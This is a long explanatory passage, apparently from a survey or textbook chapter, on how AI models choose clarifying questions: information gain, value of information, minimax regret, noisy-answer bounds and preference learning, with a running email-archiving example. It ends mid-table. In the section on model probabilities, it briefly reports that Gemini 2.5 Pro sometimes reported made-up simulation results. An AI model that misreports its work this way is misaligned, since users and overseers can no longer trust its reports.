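PICK works only with languages in which a computer can determine exactly what one candidate accepts and another rejects. Regular expressions and temporal logic meet this condition, as do access-control policies if the software limits how many people and resources it considers. The prototype for policies still took a few seconds to find each example, so the researchers computed the examples before the study.

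No algorithm can always determine whether one database query's results include all of another's, and the same is true of programs in general-purpose languages such as Python. One alternative is differential testing, running two programs on many inputs and looking for different outputs. *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents reconstruct hidden programs, uses this to check an agent's attempt. But two programs may agree on every input tried and still differ on another.

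TiCoder relies on tests suggested by a language model, and asking about one may not rule out any candidates. In one case, the top-ranked test gave an empty list to a function that was not meant to handle one. Among 80 candidates, 8 passed the test, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when it ranks tests, so the near-even split of 8 to 11 made this one look informative. But the right answer was "undefined", which eliminated no candidates. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

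### When the right program is missing

Even with good examples and careful answers, a person can select a correct program only if one is among the candidates. To measure how often models fail to produce one, Fakhoury and colleagues had them write 100 programs for each of several hundred short Python exercises. They used a reference solution to answer TiCoder's questions, so the answers were always correct. On one set of exercises, GPT-4's first choice was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. None of the 100 programs was correct for about 13% of the exercises, compared with 56% for the weakest model on another set.

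Current models would fail on far fewer of these exercises, but a model can still write bug-free code that implements the wrong interpretation of a request. Prasad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will spend less effort rejecting obvious errors and more deciding what only they can decide, such as which date formats to allow.

Distinguishing examples are a poor way to discover a missing candidate, because the software chooses them to separate the candidates it already has. This is why the email assistant's four questions never revealed that the owner wanted to keep attachments from known senders.

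One remedy is to keep asking for judgments after a single candidate remains, which PICK can do by showing more cases that the candidate accepts or rejects. The example has 16 kinds of email, and the owner has judged four. The surviving rule, which archives everything, is wrong about four of the other 12, those with both a known sender and an attachment. Showing the owner one of these 12 at random would expose the error one time in three, and showing two different ones would expose it about 58% of the time. An error that affected only one kind of email would be much harder to find.

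### Why it helps to end with no candidate

When the user eliminates every candidate, they at least know that something has gone wrong. They may have misjudged an example, the language model may have misunderstood the request, or they may not have decided what they want. In the access-control study, people who had only the list rarely rejected all the policies. Those who got it wrong usually chose a policy that was slightly too strict or too permissive. A policy that is too permissive could stay in use for months before anyone noticed that it let the wrong person edit a file.

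The warning can also be false. Some PICK users eliminated a correct policy and would have to start again unnecessarily. Occasional false warnings are acceptable when a wrong program could do lasting damage, but they may not be for a throwaway script that the user can easily check.

PICK makes a second attempt easier by keeping the user's earlier judgments. The user revises the description, the language model writes new candidates, and PICK checks them against all those judgments before requesting more. If the user has already said to keep a colleague's contract in the inbox, that answer counts against any new rule that would archive it.

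## Which question to ask next, and when to stop

PICK and TiCoder favour examples that split the candidates fairly evenly, which makes sense when every wrong program is a failure. In other tasks, some differences between candidates barely affect what the assistant does, while mistakes about others have serious consequences. The best question may then split the candidates unevenly, and sometimes no question is worth the effort of answering.

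### Information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain the assistant is about the intent. If θ (theta) stands for a candidate and p(θ) for its probability, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(θ) × log₂ p(θ)

Σ means "add up over all the candidates", and log₂ of a number is the power to which 2 is raised to give that number. Entropy is measured in bits. With 16 equally likely rules for the inbox, each probability is 1/16, log₂(1/16) is −4, and the entropy is 4 bits. Once one rule has probability 1, the entropy is 0.

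The information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

IG(q) = H − Σ p(y) × H(y)

Here y is a possible answer, p(y) is its probability, and H(y) is the entropy that would remain after it. If the owner is asked about a message that has only an attachment, either answer, "keep" or "archive", leaves eight rules and 3 bits of entropy. The gain is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. A message with all four features would be a poor choice because only one of the 16 rules archives it. The owner will almost certainly say "keep", so the gain is about 0.34 bits.

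Mistakes lower the information gained. The attachment question yields 0.53 bits instead of 1 if the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, and 0 bits if the owner answers at random.

In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their expected information. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use the same formula to test language models.

### Value of information

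Information gain doesn't account for how the assistant will use the answer. If an inbox has no attachments, the assistant can skip the question about them, but the question's information gain is still one full bit.

The value of information is the amount by which an answer should improve the assistant's action, on average. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, start from U(θ, a), the utility of taking action a when θ is the true intent. The value of acting at once is

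V = max Σ p(θ) × U(θ, a)

The assistant works out the average result of each action over all the candidates, and "max" picks the best one. The value of a question is then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(y) − V

where V(y) is the value of the best action after answer y. If the question costs the person c, the assistant should ask it only when VoI(q) is greater than c.

Suppose 20 messages have an attachment and none of the other three features, and there is a one-half chance that the owner wants messages with attachments kept. Wrongly archiving a message counts as a loss of 10, and wrongly keeping one counts as a loss of 1. Leaving all 20 in the inbox has an expected loss of 20 × 1 × ½ = 10, and archiving them all has an expected loss of 20 × 10 × ½ = 100, so without asking, the assistant should leave them. A reliable answer removes the expected loss of 10, so a question that counts as a loss of 2 is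 worth asking. If there were only one such message, the same question would not be worth asking, because leaving the message has an expected loss of only 0.5.

The most informative question may not be the most valuable. The table shows how both measures change with the probability that attachments protect a message, again for 20 messages.

| Chance that attachments protect | Information gain | Best action without asking | Value of asking |
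|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | leave | 10 |
| 9.1% (1 in 11) | 0.44 bits | either | 18.2 |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | archive | 10 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 bits | archive | 1 |

Asking is most valuable when there is a one in eleven chance that the owner would say "leave". At that probability, leaving and archiving have the same expected loss, and the assistant has the most to lose from guessing. At 5%, the owner will probably say "archive", so the answer carries little information, but asking is as valuable as it is at 50% because a "leave" answer would prevent a serious mistake.

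### Best on average or safest in the worst case

These calculations are Bayesian. The assistant gives each candidate a probability and chooses the action with the best average result. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, an owner might give the wrong answer one time in ten. If that owner says "keep" to the message with an attachment, the probability that attachments protect a message rises from 50% to 90%, though a later answer can lower it again.

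Sometimes there is no good basis for the probabilities. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses a rule that doesn't need them. Regret is how much worse an action's result is than the best result the person could have had. For each action, the assistant finds the largest regret possible under any remaining candidate, then picks the action for which this is smallest.

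Leaving the 20 messages has a maximum regret of 20, if attachments do not protect messages from archiving. Archiving them has a maximum regret of 200, if they do. The minimax assistant therefore leaves them, however likely it is that the owner would archive them. A Bayesian assistant that puts the chance of protection at 5% archives them, because the expected regret is 10 for archiving and 19 for leaving.

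The minimax assistant stops asking when its maximum regret is acceptable. If the owner can tolerate a loss of 5, it asks about the 20 messages but not about a single message, where the worst case is a loss of 1. If the answers are right, this rule guarantees that regret stays within the accepted limit, which is useful when an action is hard to undo. But the rule gives unlikely candidates the same weight as likely ones, so the assistant can keep asking long after the answer is almost certain.

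Boutilier and colleagues compared ways to choose questions under this rule. One strategy, "halve largest gap", is to always ask about the utility with the widest possible range. It has the best theoretical guarantees because it shrinks the uncertainty evenly. Another, "current solution", concentrates on utilities relevant to the decision, and it worked much better in their experiments. This is because removing uncertainty helps the owner only if it can change what the assistant does, as in the example of the inbox without attachments.

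### The trouble with looking one question ahead

Value of information as defined above assumes that the assistant will act immediately after the answer. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Craig Boutilier shows that this assumption can keep the assistant from asking useful questions. If no single answer would change the decision, the assistant gives every question a value of zero and asks none, even when two answers together would change the decision.

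Suppose the 20 messages are unread and have attachments, and each feature has a one-half chance of protecting a message from being archived. The assistant may archive the messages only if neither feature protects them, which has a probability of one quarter, so leaving them has an expected loss of 5. If the assistant asks about attachments and learns that they protect messages, it should leave the messages. If it learns that they don't, being unread still might, so leaving the messages is again better, with an expected loss of 10 compared with 100 for archiving. Neither answer changes the action, so the question has no value. The same is true of asking whether being unread protects a message.

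Yet the two questions together remove the entire expected loss of 5. The assistant needs to ask the second one only half the time, so with a penalty of 2 per question, the average penalty is 3 and the net gain is 2.

Boutilier solves this by planning the whole conversation as one decision problem, in which each step is either a question or a final decision and the person's utilities stay hidden. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, the POMDP of the title. It is much harder to compute, and Boutilier had to approximate the values in advance for the system to respond quickly. A wider choice of questions sometimes helps too. If the assistant could show the owner an unread message with an attachment, one answer would settle the matter.

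### Giving the calculation to a language model

Earlier systems needed a person to list the candidates and supply a formula for the utilities. A language model can do both from an ordinary request. In Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the example is a question about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. Their system, REVOIR, decides whether to ask which film the person means:

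1. The model lists five possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The model writes five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent.
3. After each simulated reply, REVOIR updates the probabilities and the model drafts a final answer. The model then scores how well that answer would serve each intent.
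4. REVOIR asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost, is better than answering immediately.

The user sets the length penalty by saying how many words they are willing to read and write. Messages within those limits have no penalty, and beyond them the penalty grows with length.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. A second model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. For comparison, they built a version that maximised information gain under the same word limits. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

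| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Information gain, tight word limit | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, tight word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Information gain, loose word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, loose word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Model shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With the loose limit, the information-gain version asked over three more questions than REVOIR and got slightly worse answers. It kept asking questions to become more certain of the intent, even when more certainty no longer improved the answer. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version was nearly as correct as REVOIR but again asked more questions.

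REVOIR improved correctness modestly, closing a little under half the gap between answering immediately and seeing the right answer. A method that generated 20 possible next steps and took a vote scored higher, at 0.564, but processed more than three times as much text.

The automatic grader was also imperfect. It matched human annotators in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers. The simulated user matched people's judgment of whether an answer was satisfactory more often, in 72 of 89 conversations. The difference in the number of questions is therefore better established than the small differences in correctness.

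REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, relying on the corrections instead. At one word limit, the number of questions fell from 5.2 to 2.4, with an average of 1.2 corrections. Similarly, an email assistant has less reason to ask before archiving a message, which the owner can easily restore, than before deleting it.

In a second test, REVOIR planned cooking tasks for simulated users with preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half the preferences, roughly as many as a method that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. When it was also given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions in this task. It also did better than the method that always asked, and this seems to be due more to the examples than to its choice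 of questions.

### Learning from other people's preferences

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, rely on such patterns from the start. Their system, CAPE, handles requests where the task is clear but the style of the answer isn't. A physical therapist who asks about lower back pain may want anatomical detail, while a patient may want simple advice.

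CAPE first learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to occur together. It then asks a new user up to five questions, each about one preference, such as whether they like a conversational tone. After each answer, it updates its predictions for all the preferences, including those it never asks about. It picks the question with the highest information gain or, in some domains, the one whose answer is most uncertain. In one example, a user who rejected a conversational tone next got a question about formal definitions, while a user who wanted it got one about humour.

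The researchers tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. They scored responses on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8, while a language model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) averaged 68.5. On the mathematics problems, the reinforcement-learning model asked every user the same questions, regardless of their answers.

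However, assuming that everyone had the average user's preferences, without asking any questions, scored 75.5 on average, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Choosing the questions carefully made even less difference, since carefully chosen questions closed 24% of the remaining gap and random ones closed 21%. Careful selection saved about one question per user.

This only weakly supports the premise that well-chosen questions each settle a lot. Each user cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 preferences, which meant that many questions were about things the user didn't care about. Most of CAPE's success came from data on what people usually want and which preferences go together. Similar data would help an email assistant, which could start with the rules that most owners choose and ask only where owners tend to differ. But CAPE needs complete profiles from many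 people and a fixed list of preferences, and an unusual wish may not match the profiles or be on the list.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions, but it wastes effort on clear requests and stops too early on difficult ones. Another is to stop when the assistant is confident enough, but the right level of confidence depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues showed this in a guessing game that mixed two tasks, with 1 point for correctly identifying an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing a disease. When the penalty for each question was small, the best confidence threshold they tried was 90%. When each question lost the player 0.10 points, 50% was better.

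Their own system stops when no question is worth more than the penalty for asking it, so it needs no such threshold. Across the guessing game, flight recommendations and online shopping, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing game, for example, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65.

The system did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. With a penalty of 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. If its estimates are accurate, a rule that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should score at least as well on average as never asking, so the system probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

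In theory, if asking takes no time or effort, another answer can never make the expected result worse, because a perfect reasoner could ignore it. But language models reason imperfectly, and extra conversation can distract them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found this when they varied the maximum number of clarifying questions an agent could ask in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits.

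Deng and colleagues also trained a small model to ask fewer, better questions. During training, they rewarded the model when the customer's reply raised the probability it assigned to the customer's true goal. Asking nothing earned zero, so a distracting question scored lower than no question. Across five agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task and only 0.3 extra steps overall. Rewarding information gain worked well here even though it ignores the value of the final action, perhaps because the agent needs most of the details in a customer's goal in these tasks.

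### When the model's probabilities are wrong

A value calculation is reliable only if its probabilities are. Filbry and colleagues asked language models how likely various future events were and looked for contradictions, such as giving probabilities of 60% and 50% to two outcomes that can't both happen. When they asked about related events in separate chats, the models usually contradicted themselves in more than half the cases. When they asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. An email assistant should therefore estimate the probabilities of all 16 rules together in one conversation.

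The researchers also tested how well models update their probabilities after new evidence, in games of Twenty Questions and in an invented world of proteins. Models that answered without first reasoning gave the right answer a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a correct Bayesian program did. Reasoning removed most of the error. In a harder version of the protein task, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and sometimes reported made-up results. When it could run Python code, it matched the Bayesian program.

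Longer conversations may cause further errors. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models update in a roughly Bayesian way at first but get worse as the interaction continues. Keeping the probabilities in a separate table and updating them with code would reduce this problem, because the model would not have to reconstruct them from the whole conversation.

A model's probabilities can be consistent and still be wrong about a particular person. For example, it may apply Bayes' rule exactly but start from the mistaken assumption that nearly everyone wants to keep attachments. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes were penalized ten times as heavily. The list of possible intents may also omit the true one, as when the inbox owner wanted to keep only attachments from known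 senders. After each reply, REVOIR can replace unlikely intents with new ones, which may include the missing intent.

The harm assigned to each mistake or question is also an estimate. An owner who barely minds clutter might put the harm of wrongly keeping a message at 0.1 instead of 1. Leaving the 20 messages would then do a harm of 1 on average, which is less than the harm of 2 from answering a question, so this owner would rather not be asked. The assistant cannot tell from the messages how much the owner minds clutter, lost mail and interruptions, and it needs at least a rough idea of this before it can decide what else to ask.

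## How many questions are needed

An assistant can ask fewer questions if it chooses them well, but each task still requires a minimum number. That minimum ranges from a handful to more than anyone would answer.

### The counting bound

One yes-or-no answer can sort the candidates into two groups, two answers into four, and k answers into at most 2ᵏ. To identify any one of N candidates, the assistant needs at least N groups, so k must be at least log₂ N. The 16 email rules require at least four answers, and the four questions about single features are enough. A million candidates require at least 20 answers.

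The average number of questions can be lower if some rules are more likely than others. Suppose half of all owners want everything archived, and the other 15 rules are equally common among the rest. The entropy is then 2.95 bits instead of 4. The assistant should start with a message that has all four features, because only an owner who wants everything archived would archive it. Half the time that answer identifies the rule, and the average is about three questions. The same message was a poor first choice when all 16 rules were equally likely.

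### When one answer in ten is wrong

Now suppose the owner answers wrongly at random one time in ten. If the assistant asks about each feature once, the chance of getting all four right is 0.9⁴, or 66%. It can do better by asking about each feature three times and taking the majority answer, preferably with a different message each time so that the owner doesn't just repeat an earlier reply. The probability that at least two of the three answers are right is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so the chance of getting all four features right rises to 0.972⁴, or 89%.

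Taking a fixed number of votes wastes questions when the first answers agree. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a better way to compare two items, which is to keep asking until one answer is probable enough. In the inbox, the assistant could stop asking about a feature once either "keep" or "archive" leads by two answers. The odds that the leading answer is right are then 81 to 1.

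| Method | Questions | All four features right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once about each feature | 4 | 66% |
| Majority of three | 12 | 89% |
| Majority of five | 20 | 97% |
| Stop at a lead of two | 9.8 on average | 95% |
| Stop at a lead of three | 15.0 on average | 99.5% |

Communication theory gives a limit that no method can beat. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* describes the parallel: the right candidate is like a message, and each question is like one use of an unreliable line. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) divides the bits needed by the line's channel capacity, the most information that one answer can carry on average. If a share p of answers is wrong, the capacity is

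C = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With one wrong answer in ten, C is 0.53 bits, so the assistant needs at least 4 / 0.53, or about 7.5 answers on average, to be nearly certain of the rule. This minimum rises to about 14 answers if one in five is wrong and 34 if three in ten are. Long searches can come close to the minimum, but short ones need proportionally more answers to reach a given level of confidence. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) gives a guarantee for one type of search. Under that guarantee, halving the accepted risk of a wrong result adds about two questions when one answer in ten is wrong.

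Wrong answers add fewer questions when there can only be a few of them. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and a million if the other player may lie once. The answer is 25, as *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) explains. If every answer were true, it would take 20, and asking each of those 20 questions three times would take 60. With 24 questions, the lie could come at any of them or not at all. That makes 25 possibilities for each number and 25 million in total, but 24 answers can distinguish only about 17 million.

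All these figures assume that each mistake is independent of the others. But an owner who thinks "archive" means "delete" will make the same mistake however often the assistant asks. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) call mistakes that recur each time a question is repeated "persistent errors", and consider them natural when one person gives all the answers.

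### How assumptions reduce the number

Four questions are enough for the inbox only because the assistant assumes that each feature either protects a message on its own or has no effect. Without that assumption, all 65,536 ways to sort the 16 kinds of message are possible rules, and the counting bound rises to 16 questions. The assistant then can't infer the verdict on one kind from the others, so it has to ask about all of them. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking about each kind once gets the whole rule right only 19% of the time. Asking about each kind three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 63%, but requires 48 questions.

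A weaker assumption is that features can only count in favour of keeping a message. An owner who keeps a message with an attachment would then also keep one that has an attachment and comes from a known sender. This assumption allows rules about combinations of features, including the rule the four questions missed, which keeps messages with attachments only if they come from known senders.

| Assumption | Possible rules | Minimum from counting | Questions in the worst case |
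|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature protects a message by itself or not at all | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Features only count in favour of keeping, alone or together | 167 | 8 | 10 |
| None | 65,536 | 16 | 16 |

The worst case in the middle row can exceed the minimum because, at some steps, no message splits the remaining rules evenly. For example, if an owner keeps every message with at least two features, the assistant has to ask about all four kinds of message with one feature and all six kinds with two, because it can't infer any of those verdicts from the others.

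A good guess can be much cheaper to check. Suppose the assistant suspects that the owner keeps only attachments from known senders. Under the middle assumption, three answers can confirm it:

- The owner keeps a message that has an attachment and a known sender but neither of the other features.
- The owner archives a message that has every feature except an attachment.
- The owner archives a message that has every feature except a known sender.

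A language model that can guess plausible rules from a short description may therefore save more questions than a better method of choosing them.

The differences grow quickly with the number of features. With ten features, an assistant that treats each feature separately needs ten answers, while an assistant that assumes nothing needs 1,024. But an assumption saves questions by ruling out candidates in advance, and it may rule out the right one, as it did for the owner who wanted to keep attachments only from known senders.

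### Putting things in order

An owner may want to rank newsletters instead of sorting them into two piles. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to order n items, so the counting bound is log₂(n!), which is roughly n log₂ n for long lists. Ranking 100 newsletters takes at least 525 comparisons. Standard sorting methods come close to this minimum, but few people would answer that many questions.

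Jamieson and Nowak show that fewer comparisons are needed if newsletters and the owner's taste can be treated as points on the same map. Similar newsletters are close together, and the owner prefers whichever newsletter is closer to their taste. On a two-dimensional map, 100 newsletters can be ranked in only about 12 million different orders, so the minimum falls from 525 comparisons to 24. With d dimensions and n newsletters, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to d log n.

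Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm narrows down where the owner's point can be. For any two newsletters, a line halfway between them divides the map into places closer to one and places closer to the other. The owner's choice shows which side of the line their point is on. If the line for another pair doesn't cross the remaining area, the algorithm infers the answer and skips the question. In simulations with 100 items, it never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions.

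Choosing questions at random loses nearly all of this advantage. Even if the owner compared a random half of the 4,950 possible pairs on a flat map, the answers would have at most about a one in four chance of settling the whole order. More questions are wasted if the program can draw the same pair more than once. A formula in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an average of about 45,000 draws for every pair to come up at least once.

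Real judgments fit the map less well. Jamieson and Nowak tested an error-tolerant version of the algorithm on people's ratings of how similar 100 sounds were. Using a flat map, it needed about 15% of all possible comparisons, or roughly 700. Its rankings disagreed with people's judgments on 31% of pairs. Most of this disagreement came from the map itself, since even the ranking that used all the data disagreed on 23%.

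Mistakes also increase the number of comparisons needed for sorting. Gu and Xu proved that if one answer in ten is wrong, sorting a long list of n items takes about 2.28 × n log₂ n comparisons. About 1.88 × n log₂ n of these are needed to get enough information to determine the order, because each answer provides only 0.53 bits. The other 0.39 × n log₂ n check that neighbouring items are in the right order, which can't be inferred from the rest of the ranking. If the owner will compare each pair only once, no method can reliably get the entire order right.

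### Finding how much each feature matters

An owner may also care a lot about attachments, somewhat about known senders and hardly at all about age. As in conjoint analysis, the preference model can give each feature a weight and score an option by adding up the weights of its features. If there are three weights and they sum to 1, the possible combinations form a triangle. Each time the owner chooses between two options, the choice rules out the combinations on one side of a straight line across the triangle.

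With more weights, the triangle becomes a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides in several dimensions. In the early 2000s, Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed a polyhedral method for market research, in which each question is meant to cut the remaining shape roughly in half. The method works well in practice, but successive cuts can be almost parallel. The shape may then become very thin but stay long, which leaves some weights uncertain.

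The method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) avoids this by making cuts at right angles to each other. For N weights, it asks N − 1 questions per round. Each round reduces the guaranteed limit on the error to at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) times its previous value. Reducing that limit to a tenth of its starting value takes at most 68 questions for five weights and 440 for eleven, though the method may need far fewer in practice.

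The guarantee requires every answer to be correct. A wrong answer rules out the person's true weights, and later questions search only the weights that remain. A Bayesian method would only assign the true weights a lower probability.

Hard questions also count the same as easy ones in the mathematics. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the person chooses between two gambles. One pays 0.5 with a probability of 0.751 and otherwise nothing. The other pays 1.5 with a probability of 0.246, 2.5 with a probability of 0.003, and otherwise nothing. The question cuts the shape exactly where the method requires, but many people would have to guess, which violates the assumption that answers are correct.

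When there are a hundred attributes, as with some listings of homes or cars, finding every weight is impractical. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, assume that a buyer cares about at most five. Their method, FHDR, has three phases:

1. **Discard groups.** FHDR divides 100 attributes into 15 groups of up to seven. For each group, it shows two real items described only by those attributes. The buyer picks one, or says that none of the attributes matter, in which case FHDR discards the group.
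2. **Find the important attributes.** It tests smaller and smaller sets of the remaining attributes until it knows which ones matter. This takes at most 21 questions and 11 on average in the default setting.
3. **Compare items.** It asks about items described only by the important attributes until it can identify the buyer's favourite.

With simulated buyers, FHDR needed 29 questions on average when two attributes mattered and 42 when five did. An older method that estimates all the weights needed about 1,100. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that only a few attributes matter. There are about 79 million ways to choose up to five attributes from 100, so any method that finds the right set through yes-or-no questions needs at least 27 of them in the worst case. FHDR's first two phases need at most 36.

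The evidence for the assumption is reasonable but limited. Liao and colleagues asked 30 people which attributes they had considered when comparing cars, houses or basketball players, and more than 80% named five or fewer. But people may overlook some of the attributes that influence them. When the same 30 people tried FHDR on cars, 18 preferred its recommendations and 8 preferred those of a method that asked them to select attributes first.

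FHDR also assumes that buyers make no mistakes. Suppose a buyer cares about three attributes in three different groups and wrongly says "none of these matter" one time in ten. FHDR then has a 27% chance of discarding at least one of the three in the first phase. The later phases never show a discarded attribute again, so the buyer cannot correct the mistake.

### Numbers from experiments

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues needed 900 comparisons, and less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Hired raters in their other experiments took three to five seconds per comparison. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips directly, and it produced a less elegant backflip than the comparisons did.

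The neural network that learned from the comparisons could represent far too many reward formulas for 900 answers to single out one. It didn't need to find a particular formula, because many of them lead to a good backflip. The counting bound applies to the distinctions that affect the result, and there may be far fewer of these than the network can make.

Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary training on a set of simulated robot tasks with 700 human comparisons. They used 5,500 for Atari games, with mixed results. On most of the robot tasks, human answers were at least half as useful as perfect ones, and sometimes equally useful. The timing of the questions also mattered. When all the comparisons came at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips had not shown the situations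 the agent would later reach.

A demonstration can replace some comparisons. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used one video and 350 human ratings to teach a backflip. *CRED* (2026) used only six questions per task to learn simpler preferences, such as whether a robot should cross grass to save time. An hour of comparisons may be reasonable for a skill that a robot will use for years, but a person would much more readily answer six questions than 900 to have their inbox sorted.

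Requests to AI agents usually leave only a few things open, so a short list of questions should be enough. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 171 requests for information from databases, which an agent had to turn into SQL queries. Each request had 3.6 known ambiguities on average, such as asking for a ranking of products without saying what to rank them by. The researchers told the agent, Claude Opus 4.8, to ask two, four, six or ten questions first, and the same model played the user. They also tested an agent with no limit on questions and one using their own system, PlanPool, which keeps a list of planned questions and makes the agent ask or deliberately drop each one before it answers.

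| How the agent asked | Questions per request | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Told to ask two | about 2 | 64.9% |
| Free to choose | 2.3 | 74.3% |
| PlanPool | 4.2 | 81.3% |
| Told to ask ten | 9.5 | 88.9% |

Asking more questions clearly helped, and the agent stopped too early when it could choose how many to ask. But when told to ask ten, it asked an average of 2.9 about points that made no important difference and 1.8 that the simulated user lacked the information to answer. Another 4.8 matched known ambiguities, but each request had only 3.6 of those on average, so some questions must have addressed the same ambiguity. The agent asked more than twice as many questions as PlanPool, but its accuracy was less than eight percentage points higher.

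These numbers come from a favourable test. Li, Gong and colleagues kept only requests that the agent could handle correctly once it had all the missing details. The simulated user also never got tired or annoyed. A real person who has answered five pointless questions may answer the sixth less carefully, even if that one matters.

### Why later questions add less

Answers can provide at most as much information about the intent as there was uncertainty at the start. For the 16 rules, that is 4 bits, however many questions the assistant asks. If it asks 20 questions, the answers average at most 0.2 bits each.

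Each repeat of a question can add much less information than the last. If one answer in ten is wrong, the first answer about attachments gives 0.53 bits. A second answer about attachments gives 0.21 bits on average, because the assistant can already predict it fairly well. If the first two agree, a third gives only 0.03 bits. The chance of getting the whole rule right also rises more slowly as questions are added. Going from 4 to 12 questions raises it by about 24 percentage points, and going from 12 to 20 raises it by about 7.

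Questions can overlap. Someone who wants products ranked by revenue has probably also answered whether the product with the most revenue should come first. A good questioner starts with the points that matter most, so later answers are less likely to change what the assistant does.

Some points will remain uncertain whatever the assistant asks, because the person doesn't know the answer or has never decided. An assistant with a fixed quota of ten questions will ask about them anyway. It would do better to choose, tell the person what it assumed, and let them correct it.

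## What AI assistants ask when a request is incomplete

An assistant must notice that a request leaves something open before it can choose between asking a clarifying question and assuming an answer. The request may contain an ambiguous phrase. For example, a user who wants "old newsletters" archived could mean older than a month or older than a year. The request may also lack a fact, such as the address of the lawyer who should receive a contract. Or the user may not have made a choice yet, such as which newsletters to keep. The user can explain the phrase or supply the address from memory, but to say which newsletters to keep, they have to decide on the spot.

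In each case the assistant can ask, state an assumption and go ahead, or guess silently. Sometimes it can also find the answer itself, for example by looking for the lawyer's address in earlier emails.

People often guess too. According to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people following another person's instructions rarely asked about ambiguous phrases. They acted on what they presumed the other person meant, even though this could waste steps later.

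### How often assistants notice a gap

The question "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, some ambiguous like this one and some clear. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. But most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments may reflect a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

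More recent research agents, which search the web and write long reports, also tend to start without asking clarifying questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory report. In the 176 cases where the final wording added something, the first version had lacked scope, such as a time period or a population, in 45% of cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

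The researchers then removed such details from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents. On one set of questions, removing all the details cut GPT-5.4's average score for meeting the original question's requirements from 0.61 to 0.22. The other two agents' scores fell by a similar proportion. The table shows how the agents responded to the stripped questions in that set.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
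|---|---|---|---|
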